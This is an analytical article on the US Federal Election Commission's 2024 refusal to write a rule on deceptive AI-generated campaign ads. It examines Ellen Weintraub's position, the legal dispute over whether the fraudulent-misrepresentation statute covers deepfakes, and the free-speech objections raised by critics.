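# Free speech and agency-authority objections to Ellen Weintraub's position on AI in campaign ads

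## What Weintraub asked for and how the election commission voted

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US federal campaign finance law. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to write a rule against deliberately deceptive AI-generated content in campaign ads. The main worry was deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated audio, video or images of people saying or doing things they did not say or do. The commission invited public comment, considered the matter for about a year, and declined to write the rule in September 2024. Ellen Weintraub, one of its three Democrats, supported the request by then, and she cast the only vote against the guidance that her five colleagues adopted instead.

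Opponents of a rule mainly objected that Congress had given the FEC no power over false content in ads and that a rule would threaten political speech that the First Amendment protects. Most of these critics were responding to Public Citizen and did not name Weintraub, who in 2023 had not yet taken a public position on the legal question.

The FEC has six commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In 2023 and 2024, three were Republicans and three were Democrats. A rule needs four votes, so neither party could pass one alone. Democrats have complained for years that this lets Republican commissioners block meaningful regulation, according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*. In the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), a briefing for members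 of Congress, the analyst R. Sam Garrett warned that if Congress told the FEC to write AI rules without giving further guidance, the commissioners might still not reach four votes.

Weintraub joined the commission in 2002 after a unanimous Senate confirmation. Before that she had practised political law at the firm Perkins Coie and worked as counsel to the House Ethics Committee. She chaired the FEC in 2013 and 2019, and her colleagues elected her chair again for 2025. Her official FEC biography, *Ellen L. Weintraub*, presents her as a consistent advocate of enforcement and disclosure and lists well over a hundred statements she issued in enforcement cases. In June 2015 she filed a rulemaking petition with her own agency. In September 2019, before generative AI was a campaign issue, she convened a symposium on digital disinformation.

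A few weeks into her term as chair, President Donald Trump told Weintraub in a letter dated January 31, 2025, that she was removed from the commission, effective immediately. She made the letter public on February 6 and disputed its legality, replying that there was a lawful way to replace a commissioner and that Trump had not used it. All the votes on AI in campaign ads described below came before the letter.

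### The law and the petition

Public Citizen based its request on 52 U.S.C. § 30124, a section of the Federal Election Campaign Act that bans two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation.

Part (a) applies to federal candidates, their employees and agents, and organisations under their control. They may not pretend to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. In 2002, the FEC gave the example of a candidate who sends out letters containing damaging statements about an opponent and falsely attributes the letters to that opponent. Sean Cooksey, the commission's Republican chairman in 2024, quoted this example in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. The commission used "damaging" to describe communications intended to suppress votes for the person misrepresented.

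Part (b) covers more people than part (a) but less conduct. It bars anyone from falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. Under both parts, anyone who willfully and knowingly joins in such a scheme also breaks the law.

Neither part mentions AI. The legal dispute was over whether part (a), which plainly covers a lie about who is speaking, also covers a lie about what an opponent said or did.

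Public Citizen wanted the FEC to answer yes, for AI content, by amending the regulation that implements part (a). That regulation repeats the statute almost word for word. The three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), quoted the proposed terms in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* when they later moved to reject them. The penalties would apply if a candidate or a candidate's agent used "deliberately false AI-generated content" to fraudulently misrepresent another candidate or a party. The typical case was a deepfake clip in which an opponent appears to say or do something they never said or did. Public Citizen was especially worried about a "blockbuster deepfake video" that goes viral just before Election Day, when voters have no way to find out that it is fake.

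The proposal would not have restricted the ordinary use of AI in making ads. It also would have exempted any ad that carried a clear and conspicuous notice that AI had generated the content and that it did not represent real events. Parody that deceived nobody would have stayed lawful too. Public Citizen described its target as deception that went "well beyond any First Amendment protections for political expression, opinion, or satire".

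Part (a) also binds only candidates and their agents, so a rule under it could not cover a deepfake from an outside group such as an independent political committee or a nonprofit. Public Citizen acknowledged in an October 2023 comment that any such regulation would have "limited reach", and Cooksey cited that comment against the petition.

### From deadlock to a unanimous vote

The commission first took up the idea on June 22, 2023, in response to an earlier petition that Public Citizen had filed in May. In April, the Republican National Committee had already used AI to make a video of a dystopian second Biden term, which it released in response to President Joe Biden's re-election announcement. The committee disclosed that the video was AI-generated.

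The commissioners voted on whether to ask the public for comments on the petition, not on whether to adopt a rule. They split 3-3 along party lines, so the petition went no further. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, said that the FEC could police only two frauds: a candidate's agent posing as another candidate's agent, and a fundraiser falsely claiming to act for a campaign. He supported asking Congress for wider powers. The Democratic chairwoman, Dara Lindenbaum, largely agreed with him on the law. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* quotes her as "skeptical" that the commission had jurisdiction, but she voted to take comments, hoping they would produce ideas useful to the agency or to Congress.

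Weintraub also voted yes, for procedural reasons. *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* (Gersony, 2023) reports that she did not weigh in on jurisdiction. She pointed out that commenters often address that question, and said, "I think it's important to engage with the public on these topics." At this stage, critics who held that the FEC lacked authority could disagree only with her preference for hearing the arguments before closing the matter.

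Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, called the outcome a "shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency". On July 13 the group filed a second petition, which the commission eventually disposed of. The same day, several members of Congress wrote to the FEC to express disappointment at the June deadlock.

On the second attempt, on August 10, 2023, the commission voted 6-0 to seek comments. Vicktoria Allen's *Certification* (2023), the official record of the vote, lists all six commissioners in favour: Shana Broussard, Cooksey, Dickerson, Lindenbaum, Trey Trainor and Weintraub. The three Republicans had changed their votes only on taking comments, which did not commit them to supporting a rule. The Congressional Research Service noted that at least some commissioners still appeared to doubt that the agency had the authority to act or that the misrepresentation law was the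 right law to use.

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments from party committees, advocacy groups on the left and right, members of Congress and private citizens. In a joint comment, 52 members of Congress asked for more than Public Citizen had. They wanted the FEC to apply the misrepresentation law to AI-generated ads and also to require disclaimers on ads made with AI.

### Two drafts and three tallies

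Nearly a year passed before the commissioners voted on the petition again. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had its own plan for AI labels on political ads. In the meantime, Cooksey and Weintraub publicly disagreed about that plan, sending the FCC opposing letters in June 2024.

On August 8, 2024, the three Republicans circulated a draft rejection of the petition. Their first reason was that the FEC "lacks the statutory authority" for such a rule. They also held that the agency had no technical expertise in AI, that campaigns had so far used it too little to show significant harm, and that Congress should make the change Public Citizen wanted. Three votes could not pass the draft, and the commission held it over when it was on the agenda for August 15 and August 29. On August 28, Cooksey and Lindenbaum announced that they were working toward a "consensus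 resolution" (Bloomberg Law, *US Election Officials to Decide on Rules for AI-Created Ads*, 2024).

The compromise appeared on September 10 in two documents, a new notice rejecting the petition and an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law and creates no new binding duty. Its sponsors were Democrats Broussard and Lindenbaum and Republicans Dickerson and Trainor, so it had four votes before the meeting began, without Cooksey or Weintraub. In *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024), the sponsors wrote that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses.

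The commission met on September 19. Its agenda, *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (FEC, 2024), listed the Republican rejection from August as Draft A, the bipartisan rejection as Draft B, and the interpretive rule as a separate item. The FEC (2024) announced that day that it had approved a notice of disposition and the interpretive rule, but gave no vote counts.

The fullest count comes from Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), two lawyers at Holtzman Vogel, a firm that had opposed the petition. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* reported that the commission "refused" to start a rulemaking by a vote of 3-1 with two abstentions, then voted 5-1 for the notice of disposition and 5-1 for the interpretive rule. The first tally is puzzling because the FEC needs four votes to adopt anything. It was most likely a vote on Draft A, which had exactly three sponsors and would have failed by one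 vote. Cooksey's statement fits this reading, since he identified the adopted notice as the one dated September 10.

The vote on the guidance is better documented than the vote on the notice of disposition. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) also reports a 5-1 vote on the guidance and names Weintraub as the only commissioner against. The 5-1 figure for the notice comes from Torchinsky and Roberts, who did not name the dissenter, though it was very probably Weintraub again.

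The two proposed rejections differed in substance. In Draft A, the Republicans wanted the commission to declare that it had no power to make the rule. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives a softer reason for the version that passed, namely that the existing ban is already "technology neutral" and the commission will apply it case by case. Still, the Congressional Research Service gathered from the discussion at the meeting that a majority of commissioners thought they lacked authority for anything broader.

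### Weintraub and the other Democrats

By this point Weintraub had moved from asking for comments to backing the petition. Common Dreams reported on the day of the vote that she supported it and that Lindenbaum and Broussard did not. She and Cooksey, who was on the other side, each issued a statement on the decision.

The split among the three Democrats makes the authority objection harder to dismiss as partisan. Lindenbaum had voiced doubts about the commission's jurisdiction as early as June 2023, when she was voting with Weintraub. Broussard's view of the legal question is less clear, because the statement she and Lindenbaum issued in September 2024 does not argue it.

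Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, called the guidance "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would pass the bipartisan AI bills then before the Senate. They noted that more than a dozen states had enacted laws on AI in campaign ads that year, some prohibiting deepfakes and some requiring disclaimers. They doubted that formal rules would be enough, since a rogue actor set on swaying an election is unlikely to attach a disclaimer to its own misinformation. They also valued the agreement itself, crediting their work with Dickerson and Trainor and arguing that "Nonpartisan threats require bipartisan solutions." They shared Weintraub's concern about deepfakes but disagreed with her about what the commission should do under this statute, weeks before an election.

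### Who objected, and on which ground

The commissioners' objections below come from their own statements. The outside groups' objections are those for which the Republican commissioners cited the groups' comments, and a group may have raised others. All the outside comments addressed the petition.

- Dickerson and Trainor, Republican commissioners: authority.
- Cooksey, Republican chairman in 2024: authority and free speech.
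- The Republican National Committee: authority and free speech.
- Holtzman Vogel, a law firm: authority.
- The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group: authority. Its comment, the Institute for Free Speech's *REG 2023-02* (2024), arrived in January 2024, after the comment period had closed.
- The Administrative Law Clinic at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School: free speech.

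## Whether the law on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deepfakes

The critics' most widely shared objection was that the FEC had no power to write the rule. The Scalia Law clinic, whose comment Cooksey cited only on free speech, raised it too. The clinic argued that the law "penalizes only misrepresentation of campaign authority or who has sponsored the message", according to Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*. The Democratic National Committee told the FEC that it did have the authority.

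### The narrow reading

Cooksey set out the objection most fully in his statement of September 19, 2024. He pointed out that the FEC may make rules only as "necessary to carry out the provisions" of the Federal Election Campaign Act. Congress never gave the agency a general power over fraud in elections, so a rule on deepfakes must be based on something the Act already prohibits.

Only part (a) of § 30124 could plausibly cover deepfakes. Under it, a candidate may not "fraudulently misrepresent himself" as speaking or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party, and the dispute is over what those words mean. Critics read them as requiring a lie about who the speaker is or whom the speaker represents. Dickerson told the commission in August 2023 that the provision is "directed at fraudulent agency", meaning a false claim to work for somebody else. The Institute for Free Speech gives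 the example of Candidate Smith's campaign putting out a damaging ad that purports to come from Candidate Jones's campaign.

Suppose instead that Smith's campaign runs a fake video of Jones accepting a bribe, and the ad truthfully names Smith's campaign as its sponsor. On the narrow reading, part (a) does not apply, because Smith has lied about what Jones did but not about whose ad it is. Holtzman Vogel said, in a sentence Cooksey quoted, that the law "is not a general false statements prohibition". The firm added that it did not approve of such ads, but that "not everything that seems wrong or immoral is prohibited by that statute". The Republican National Committee likewise denied that the law bans false representations in campaign communications "writ large".

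Cooksey and the Institute for Free Speech both compared a damaging deepfake to defamation, which is a matter for the courts. That comparison doesn't prove much by itself, since one act can break two laws. A letter forged to look as if it came from an opponent's campaign might well be defamatory, and part (a) would still cover it.

Dickerson's better argument was that if a fake video breaks the law because it shows an opponent doing something that never happened, then a deceptively airbrushed photograph or a made-up account of a private conversation must break it too. He also complained at the August 2023 meeting that Public Citizen had cited no case or enforcement action that supported such a power, according to the live captions (FEC, 2023).

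### Public Citizen's reading

Public Citizen replied that a deepfake *is* a lie about who is speaking. The group argued in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) that a campaign that fakes an opponent's words speaks "for" that opponent. Viewers think they are hearing the opponent when the real speaker is the campaign.

The two sides disagree about which speaker matters when an ad contains a deepfake. The critics ask whether the ad misleads viewers about who sponsored it, while Public Citizen asks whether the clip misleads them about the person who appears to talk in it.

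In its October comment, Public Citizen (2023) used this distinction to explain why naming the sponsor would not be enough. If a campaign claims in a leaflet that its opponent believes the sun revolves around the earth, readers who see the sponsor's name know who is making the claim. If the campaign instead posts a deepfake of the opponent saying it, viewers cannot tell from the sponsor's name that the words are invented. They would need a notice that the video is fake, which is why the proposed rule exempted ads that carried one.

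The difficulty is the wording of the statute. Part (a) prohibits candidates from misrepresenting *themselves* as speaking for someone else. Public Citizen's proposed rule would have applied when candidates "fraudulently misrepresent other candidates", which is a different act. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), which supported the petition, made a similar change by paraphrasing the statute as barring a candidate from misrepresenting "that another candidate is speaking". That describes a deepfake well, but it isn't quite what Congress wrote. The phrase "for or on behalf of" somewhat helps the petition's supporters, because speaking "for" a person can mean speaking in that person's place, but the section's title, "Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", helps their opponents.

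Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy accepted the consequence Dickerson had drawn, writing that the ban on fraudulent communications should apply equally to fakes made with Photoshop or a voice actor. This is consistent, but it makes their claim much broader. On their reading, part (a) would have covered doctored photographs of opponents for decades, and neither group cited a case in which the FEC had enforced it that way.

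Public Citizen also borrowed a test for fraudulent misrepresentation that Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, proposed in 2018. Its criteria were a false identity for the speaker, the lack of an adequate disclaimer, believability and an intent to deceive. Public Citizen argued that deceptive deepfakes meet all four. But Goodman was writing about fundraising under part (b), and he thought an accurate disclaimer normally defeats a charge of misrepresentation. His test therefore helps Public Citizen only if one already accepts that naming the sponsor does not stop a deepfake from being a misrepresentation.

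The provision's history is of limited use to either side. Congress adopted it in 1974, after Richard Nixon's 1972 campaign ran fake ads in which Edmund Muskie, a Democratic rival, seemed to support the Cuban government. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic (2023) asked the FEC to imagine a modern Nixon aide who makes an AI video of Muskie saying the same thing and pays to run it online, and argued that only the technology would be different. If the aide hid the campaign's role, as Nixon's operatives did, the critics would have no reason to disagree, because Cooksey accepted that part (a) already bans AI content that fits its terms. The dispute is over a video that openly names its sponsor, which Nixon's fake ads did not do.

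### What the commission and the courts have decided

Holtzman Vogel observed in its comment that the FEC seldom decides cases under part (a). The cases Cooksey collected favour the narrow reading, but none involved a realistic fake of an opponent.

The closest case is MUR 3690, an FEC enforcement case (MUR stands for "Matter Under Review"). The National Republican Congressional Committee had sent a satirical mailer that falsely attributed statements to an opposing candidate, with a disclaimer identifying the true source. The commission saw no violation, and its 1993 legal analysis found "no deceit or fraud of the type required". But the mailer was obvious satire, which Public Citizen would have exempted anyway, so the case does not show how the commission would have treated a fake that readers were meant to believe.

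MUR 6578, from 2014, contains the clearest statement of the narrow reading. It concerned Doug LaMalfa's campaign and a website that damaged another candidate, Aanestad. According to the analysis, the site "would have had to misrepresent that its source was Aanestad" to break the law, and it had not suggested this. This test concerns the source of a message, as the critics say. However, the passage does not address fabricated speech, so Public Citizen could still argue that a deepfake makes its victim look like the source.

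The two court cases are less relevant because both arose from fundraising. In FEC v. Novacek (2010), a federal court in Texas ruled that the founder of the Republican Victory Committee had violated part (b) by raising nearly $50,000 while falsely presenting the committee as an official representative of the Republican Party. Public Citizen cited the case for its definition of fraud, under which a misrepresentation must be "reasonably calculated to deceive persons of ordinary prudence and comprehension". In United States v. Prall (2019), a criminal case over sham political committees, the court described § 30124 as a law that "governs fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority" and not fraudulent fundraising in general. Cooksey reasonably cited that sentence to support his reading, but the court had no reason to consider how part (a) applies to a fabricated video.

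### Weintraub's 2004 statement and her later position

Cooksey also relied on a statement that Weintraub had signed twenty years earlier, in MUR 5089. In August 2000 the campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican candidate for Congress in California, mailed voters a letter with the letterhead and return address of the "Orange County Democrats". Its signers said they were "shocked and outraged" that Loretta Sanchez, Matta Tuchman's Democratic opponent, planned to hold a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion. Only small print on the back flap of the envelope disclosed that Matta Tuchman's campaign had sent the letter.

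The FEC's lawyers thought this disclaimer was enough to clear the campaign. The commissioners disagreed and voted 4-2 to find reason to believe the campaign had broken the law. They then closed the file without a penalty, partly because the case was old and the people involved had apparently left federal politics.

Weintraub, McDonald and colleagues, explaining the majority's view in *Statement of Reasons* (2004), agreed with the lawyers that "in most cases" a disclaimer shows that the sender did not intend to deceive, since it discloses the source of the mailing. The disclaimer in this case failed because a typical reader would probably have missed it. They called violations of the provision "amongst the most egregious transgressions of our Act" and promised to make them a top enforcement priority.

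The statement in the Matta Tuchman case does not directly conflict with what Weintraub said about deepfakes in 2024. Nobody in that case asked whether a fabricated recording counts as misrepresentation, and the statement does not rule out that a disclaimer could fail to correct a deception. But it is still awkward for her. Under its reasoning, disclaimers usually work because they reveal who sent the message, and a deepfake ad with a legible sponsor line does reveal that. To apply part (a) to such an ad, Weintraub would have needed something like Public Citizen's further argument that viewers can read the sponsor's name and still be wrong about who is speaking in the clip.

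Weintraub's claim was more modest than Public Citizen's. "The FEC's authority in this area is limited, but it's not nonexistent," she told Axios in August 2024, adding that the commission could and should conduct a rulemaking. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, she acknowledged the statute's limits in her statement after the September vote, but thought the FEC could have used a rule to settle how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation, what role disclaimers play and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to be illegal.

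This answer is sound as far as it goes. Even on the narrow reading, a candidate who used an opponent's cloned voice in a robocall and passed the call off as the opponent's own would break the law. The FEC can make rules about conduct the statute covers, so Cooksey's objection that the agency lacked authority applies to the rule Public Citizen drafted, not to every possible rule on deepfakes.

He could still reply that a rule confined to clear violations would add nothing to existing law. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy answered this point by noting that Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor had themselves insisted, in an unrelated enforcement case, that people are entitled to fair notice of what the law forbids "prior to civil enforcement—not after". If lawyers cannot agree whether part (a) covers a deepfake with a sponsor's name on it, candidates do not have that notice.

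The FEC's interpretive rule of September 2024 does not specify whether a false depiction of a candidate's words or actions is fraudulent misrepresentation, as The Regulatory Review noted. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, said in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the text "at least leaves the question open" and that the group would bring complaints when suitable cases appeared.

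### The images of Trump and Fauci

Both sides used the same example, from the 2024 Republican primary. In June 2023, a Twitter account associated with Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video attacking Donald Trump. The video mixed real photographs of Trump and Anthony Fauci, a leading federal health official during the COVID-19 pandemic, with AI-generated images of Trump embracing Fauci.

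Part (a) covers candidates and their agents, so a video from DeSantis's campaign meets that requirement. The images were probably damaging too, since Evers-Hillstrom's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny* describes Fauci as a "fiercely criticized figure in Republican politics". Critics of the petition, however, considered "damaging" too vague a standard.

The remaining question is whether the campaign misrepresented itself as acting for Trump. The Republican National Committee argued that it had not, as long as it did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign. Viewers saw an attack on Trump from an account that supported his rival, so few could have thought that Trump's campaign had made it.

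On Public Citizen's reading, the campaign did act "for" Trump, because it showed him doing something he never did and meant voters to believe it. Voters could see from the account name who had posted the video, but not that the embrace was fake. Mixing in real photographs made the fake ones easier to believe. A prominent notice that AI had generated the fake images would have made the video lawful.

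The narrow reading fits this case better because Trump does not say anything in the images. A campaign that clones a voice is arguably speaking in the victim's place, but a fake picture of an embrace depicts Trump without anyone speaking for him. A composite photograph would do the same. Cooksey mentioned a well-known one from 1950, when Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a picture that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking to a former leader of the American Communist Party. Both pictures were deceptive, but it is hard to describe either as a lie about who was speaking.

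### Bills in Congress

Critics also supported the narrow reading by pointing to efforts to change the law. The FEC's *Minutes of an Open Meeting* (2023) record that Weintraub moved in June 2023 to publish the first petition for comment. Dickerson objected that Public Citizen had gone to "the wrong component of the government," as quoted in The Hill's *How an FEC deadlock is deterring a push to regulate AI*, and should take the matter to Congress. Cooksey later argued that a "rash of congressional legislation" was evidence that the FEC lacked the power, since the bills would explicitly grant it.

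The bills that he named would mostly have done things that the petition did not ask for:

- The Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act would have barred *any person*, not just candidates and their agents, from distributing certain deceptive AI audio that impersonates a candidate.
- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would also have applied to any person, and covered both audio and visual media.
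- The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have made the FEC define AI-generated content and develop disclaimers for ads containing it.

Someone who thought that part (a) already covered a candidate's deepfakes would still have had good reason to want all of these bills. Senator Amy Klobuchar, for example, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act in May 2023, and in July she signed a letter telling the FEC that AI regulations were "well within" its authority. The bills show that their sponsors considered existing law inadequate or uncertain, but not that part (a) leaves out every deepfake with a named sponsor. The Supreme Court also warned in Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation (1990) against using a later proposal that never became law to interpret an existing statute.

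The FEC's own requests to Congress deserve more weight, because the FEC administers the statute. Dickerson said in June 2023 that the FEC had, with his "full support", asked Congress to expand its authority. He probably meant a December 2022 recommendation, which Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy quoted in their comment. It asked Congress to extend the ban to "all persons purporting to act on behalf of candidates" and to drop the requirement that the matter be damaging. The word "purporting" suggests that the FEC thought of the offence as impersonation. But the FEC did not ask for power over false depictions of opponents, so the request is not an admission that it lacked that power.

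Congress had not settled the question by the time the FEC voted. The Congressional Research Service reported on September 25, 2024, that no federal statute specifically addressed AI in political campaigns, and it listed twelve relevant bills from the 2023–2024 Congress. In May 2024, a Senate committee had approved one that would have required disclaimers on certain AI-generated ads. None of the bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

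### Outside groups

Cooksey also objected to the petition because part (a) does not cover super PACs and other groups that no candidate controls. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy agreed that the law had "unacceptably large gaps", which only Congress could fill. They added that part (a) would not cover a deepfake of an election official telling people with criminal convictions that they can never vote, no matter who made it, because the deepfake damages no particular candidate.

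This argument fails as a legal objection to a rule, because the limit on whom part (a) covers doesn't determine whether it prohibits deepfakes made by those people. Agencies often have power over only part of a problem. The gap is also smaller for fundraising, where part (b) applies to everyone. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that supported the petition, wanted the FEC to update its rules on deceptive AI impersonation in third parties' fundraising appeals too.

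It is much stronger as an argument about whether the rule was worth having. Public Citizen said that many of the abuses in the 2024 campaign so far had come from candidates and their agents. Its petition gave two examples from elections. One was the video of Trump and Fauci. The other was a cloned voice of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, posted by an account calling itself Chicago Lakefront News. The rule could not have applied to the Vallas clip because the FEC has no authority over city elections. In a third clip from that summer, an AI version of Trump's voice read out a post he had written attacking the governor of Iowa. That clip came from a super PAC supporting DeSantis, so the proposed rule would not have covered it either, although it would have if DeSantis's own campaign had made it.

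## Satire, vagueness and the chilling of political speech

Some critics thought a rule against deceptive deepfakes would violate the First Amendment even if the FEC had the power to make one. Much of their argument concerned one word already in the statute.

### The word "damaging"

A candidate breaks part (a) only if the misrepresentation is on a matter "damaging" to the opponent. The Institute for Free Speech argued in its January 2024 comment that this word cannot separate legal deepfakes from illegal ones, because whether a clip hurts a candidate depends on context and what each viewer infers. Bradley Smith, the institute's chairman, and Eric Wang, a senior fellow, signed the comment. They mentioned Weintraub only in a footnote about an older case.

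The vagueness objection relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Court read a limit on campaign spending narrowly so that it would not depend on the "varied understanding" of a speaker's audience. In FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life (2007), which concerned ads broadcast shortly before an election, the lead opinion rejected any test based on "amorphous considerations of intent and effect".

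The institute accepted that the word "damaging" causes little trouble if part (a) is read narrowly, because a candidate would then break the law only by also posing as somebody else, and candidates know whether they are doing that. Without that requirement, far more would depend on the meaning of "damaging". The institute considered the word even vaguer than "promote, support, attack or oppose", because a picture can hurt a candidate without any words of attack. That phrase comes from elsewhere in campaign finance law, and the FEC has struggled to define it. However, the Supreme Court upheld it against a vagueness challenge in McConnell v. FEC (2003), partly because the speakers were political parties, whose messages the Court presumed to be about elections. The same presumption would be reasonable for candidates.

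The institute then tested the word on two uses of AI from January 2024. In one, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination, released an online chatbot that imitated Phillips and answered voters' questions about his positions. The institute asked whether the chatbot would become "damaging" if it got his positions wrong, or if his campaign decided it was doing more harm than good.

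Public Citizen's proposal fairly clearly would not cover this case, because an independent super PAC is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent, and a chatbot's mistakes are not deliberate deception. The FEC's 2002 definition of "damaging" also requires an intent to suppress votes, and Phillips's supporters wanted to encourage them.

The other example was a robocall in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The national party had not sanctioned that primary, and Biden had not campaigned in it or put his name on the ballot. The institute asked how the FEC could possibly tell whether the call had damaged him.

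But Biden won the primary through a write-in campaign, so he did have votes to lose. Under the 2002 definition, the test is whether the caller meant to suppress those votes, regardless of how Biden's campaign felt about the primary. Whether a rival campaign was behind the call would be a harder question. The example is also a problem for the institute's own position, because a cloned voice that claims to be Biden is plain impersonation, which part (a) covers even on the narrow reading. If nobody can tell whether such a call is "damaging", the vagueness is in the existing statute rather than the proposed rule.

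The 2002 definition only partly answers the objection. It replaces a test of the audience's reaction with a test of the speaker's intent, and the opinion in Wisconsin Right to Life expressed distrust of both. The best reply is that neither of the institute's cases was about fraud. Courts examine intent in every fraud case, and the Supreme Court has said that an intent requirement can make a law less vague, since people who set out to deceive know they are doing it.

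Public Citizen had attached to its petition the 2018 statement by Lee Goodman, the former Republican commissioner. In it, Goodman quoted the same passages from both cases and concluded from them that the FEC needed a clearer test for misrepresentation, which supports writing a careful rule as much as writing none.

### Telling satire from deception

The petition exempted parody where "the purpose and effect is not to deceive voters". The institute replied that commissioners would have to judge the purpose and effect of jokes, and had already shown that they did this badly. Cooksey also listed the boundary between parody and unlawful misrepresentation among the questions the FEC was unprepared to answer.

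The institute's first example was MUR 7273. In the summer of 2017 the musician Kid Rock (Robert Ritchie) sold "Kid Rock for US Senate" merchandise and said he was taking a "hard look" at running. That October he told the radio host Howard Stern that he was not running. A complaint to the FEC alleged that he had become a candidate without registering, and the agency's lawyers recommended pursuing it. In October 2018 the commissioners voted 3-1 to dismiss the case, with Weintraub voting against dismissal. According to the institute, she took the campaign materials at face value.

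Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen, two Republicans in the majority, accepted that Kid Rock's Senate run was probably a parody and a concert promotion. They wrote that artists' rights would be "hollow indeed" if artists had to "parse their words" on politics to avoid an investigation. Common Cause, a watchdog group that wanted the FEC to act, was unconvinced. Detroit News' *FEC Dismisses Complaint Against Kid Rock Over His Fake Senate Campaign* quotes the group's reply that many people had also taken Donald Trump's campaign for "celebrity parody in its early stages".

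The case is only loosely comparable to deepfakes, because nobody accused Ritchie of deceiving voters about another politician. The question was whether he had to register and report money, which even a joke candidate might have to do if he raised enough. Still, Weintraub's vote would not reassure a satirist unsure how she would apply a parody exemption.

In the second example, MUR 7140, David Garrett registered a political committee called Americans for Sensible Solutions PAC as a joke, for its acronym. Under names such as "TrumpHuizenga2016", which paired Trump with the congressional candidate Bill Huizenga, he collected $432.47 and spent some of it on parking and restaurants. Because he was raising money, the case fell under part (b). The institute said the case "hinged on the subtlety of the speaker's satire" and reported that the commission split 3-3 on its lawyers' recommendation to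 proceed, then voted 4-2 to dismiss.

That overstates the role of satire. The institute's comment leaves out that in 2018 the commission found reason to believe the PAC had broken the law. Dickerson and Trainor, the two commissioners who credited the satire, relied first on evidence that Garrett had not posed as Huizenga's agent. He had registered the PAC, used its full name and marked accounts as "unofficial". They then added that the Constitution protects satire even when it isn't funny, and that Garrett "appeared to be ineptly attempting" it.

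A video from July 2024 is a better test than either case. Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", made a mock campaign ad in which an AI version of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced the video and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case summary by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Senator Klobuchar thought the video broke X's policy against deceptive media, according to the institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

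The video's words make the joke hard to miss, yet prominent politicians treated the video as deception. Public Citizen's rule would not have applied to Kohls, who was not acting for a candidate. But if Trump's campaign had posted the same clip with no label, the FEC would have had to decide whether its purpose and effect were to deceive voters. The exemption for parody does not remove this difficulty for the petition.

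### How a rule might chill lawful ads

A campaign that posted a satirical deepfake would probably escape punishment, because the FEC needs four votes to pursue a case, but it might still spend years under a complaint. The institute said that campaign operatives "routinely" file frivolous complaints, and the commission did not dismiss Garrett's case until 2021, more than four years after he stopped collecting money. A campaign lawyer asked to approve a satirical deepfake in October could easily decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Buckley describes this effect, saying that people under a vague law "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to.

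Campaigns could have avoided this risk by adding the AI notice that Public Citizen's proposal allowed for. The institute answered that many speakers would refuse because the notice would detract from their message. The commission would then have to decide whether the unlabelled ad was damaging and whether it was parody.

This answer is persuasive for satire, because explaining a joke tends to spoil it, but it is much weaker for other deepfakes. If an ad stops working once viewers know the clip is fake, it worked by fooling them, which is the conduct Public Citizen wanted to stop.

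The campaigns the rule would have covered already have to follow FEC rules and are more likely to have legal advice than someone posting memes. But Cooksey worried about the smaller ones. He expected badly designed rules to most burden people "with fewer resources to comply", just as AI was making it cheap for almost anyone to produce a good ad.

### Strict scrutiny and knowing lies

Cooksey argued that the First Amendment protects campaign speech most strongly, and that this protection does not weaken because the medium is new or software generated the words. A ban on deliberately deceptive AI ads would restrict speech because of its content, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. He thought the rule would probably fail on tailoring, because less restrictive alternatives exist. He also cited the comments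 of the Scalia Law clinic and the Republican National Committee for "serious First Amendment concerns" about any FEC attempt to restrict AI in campaign ads.

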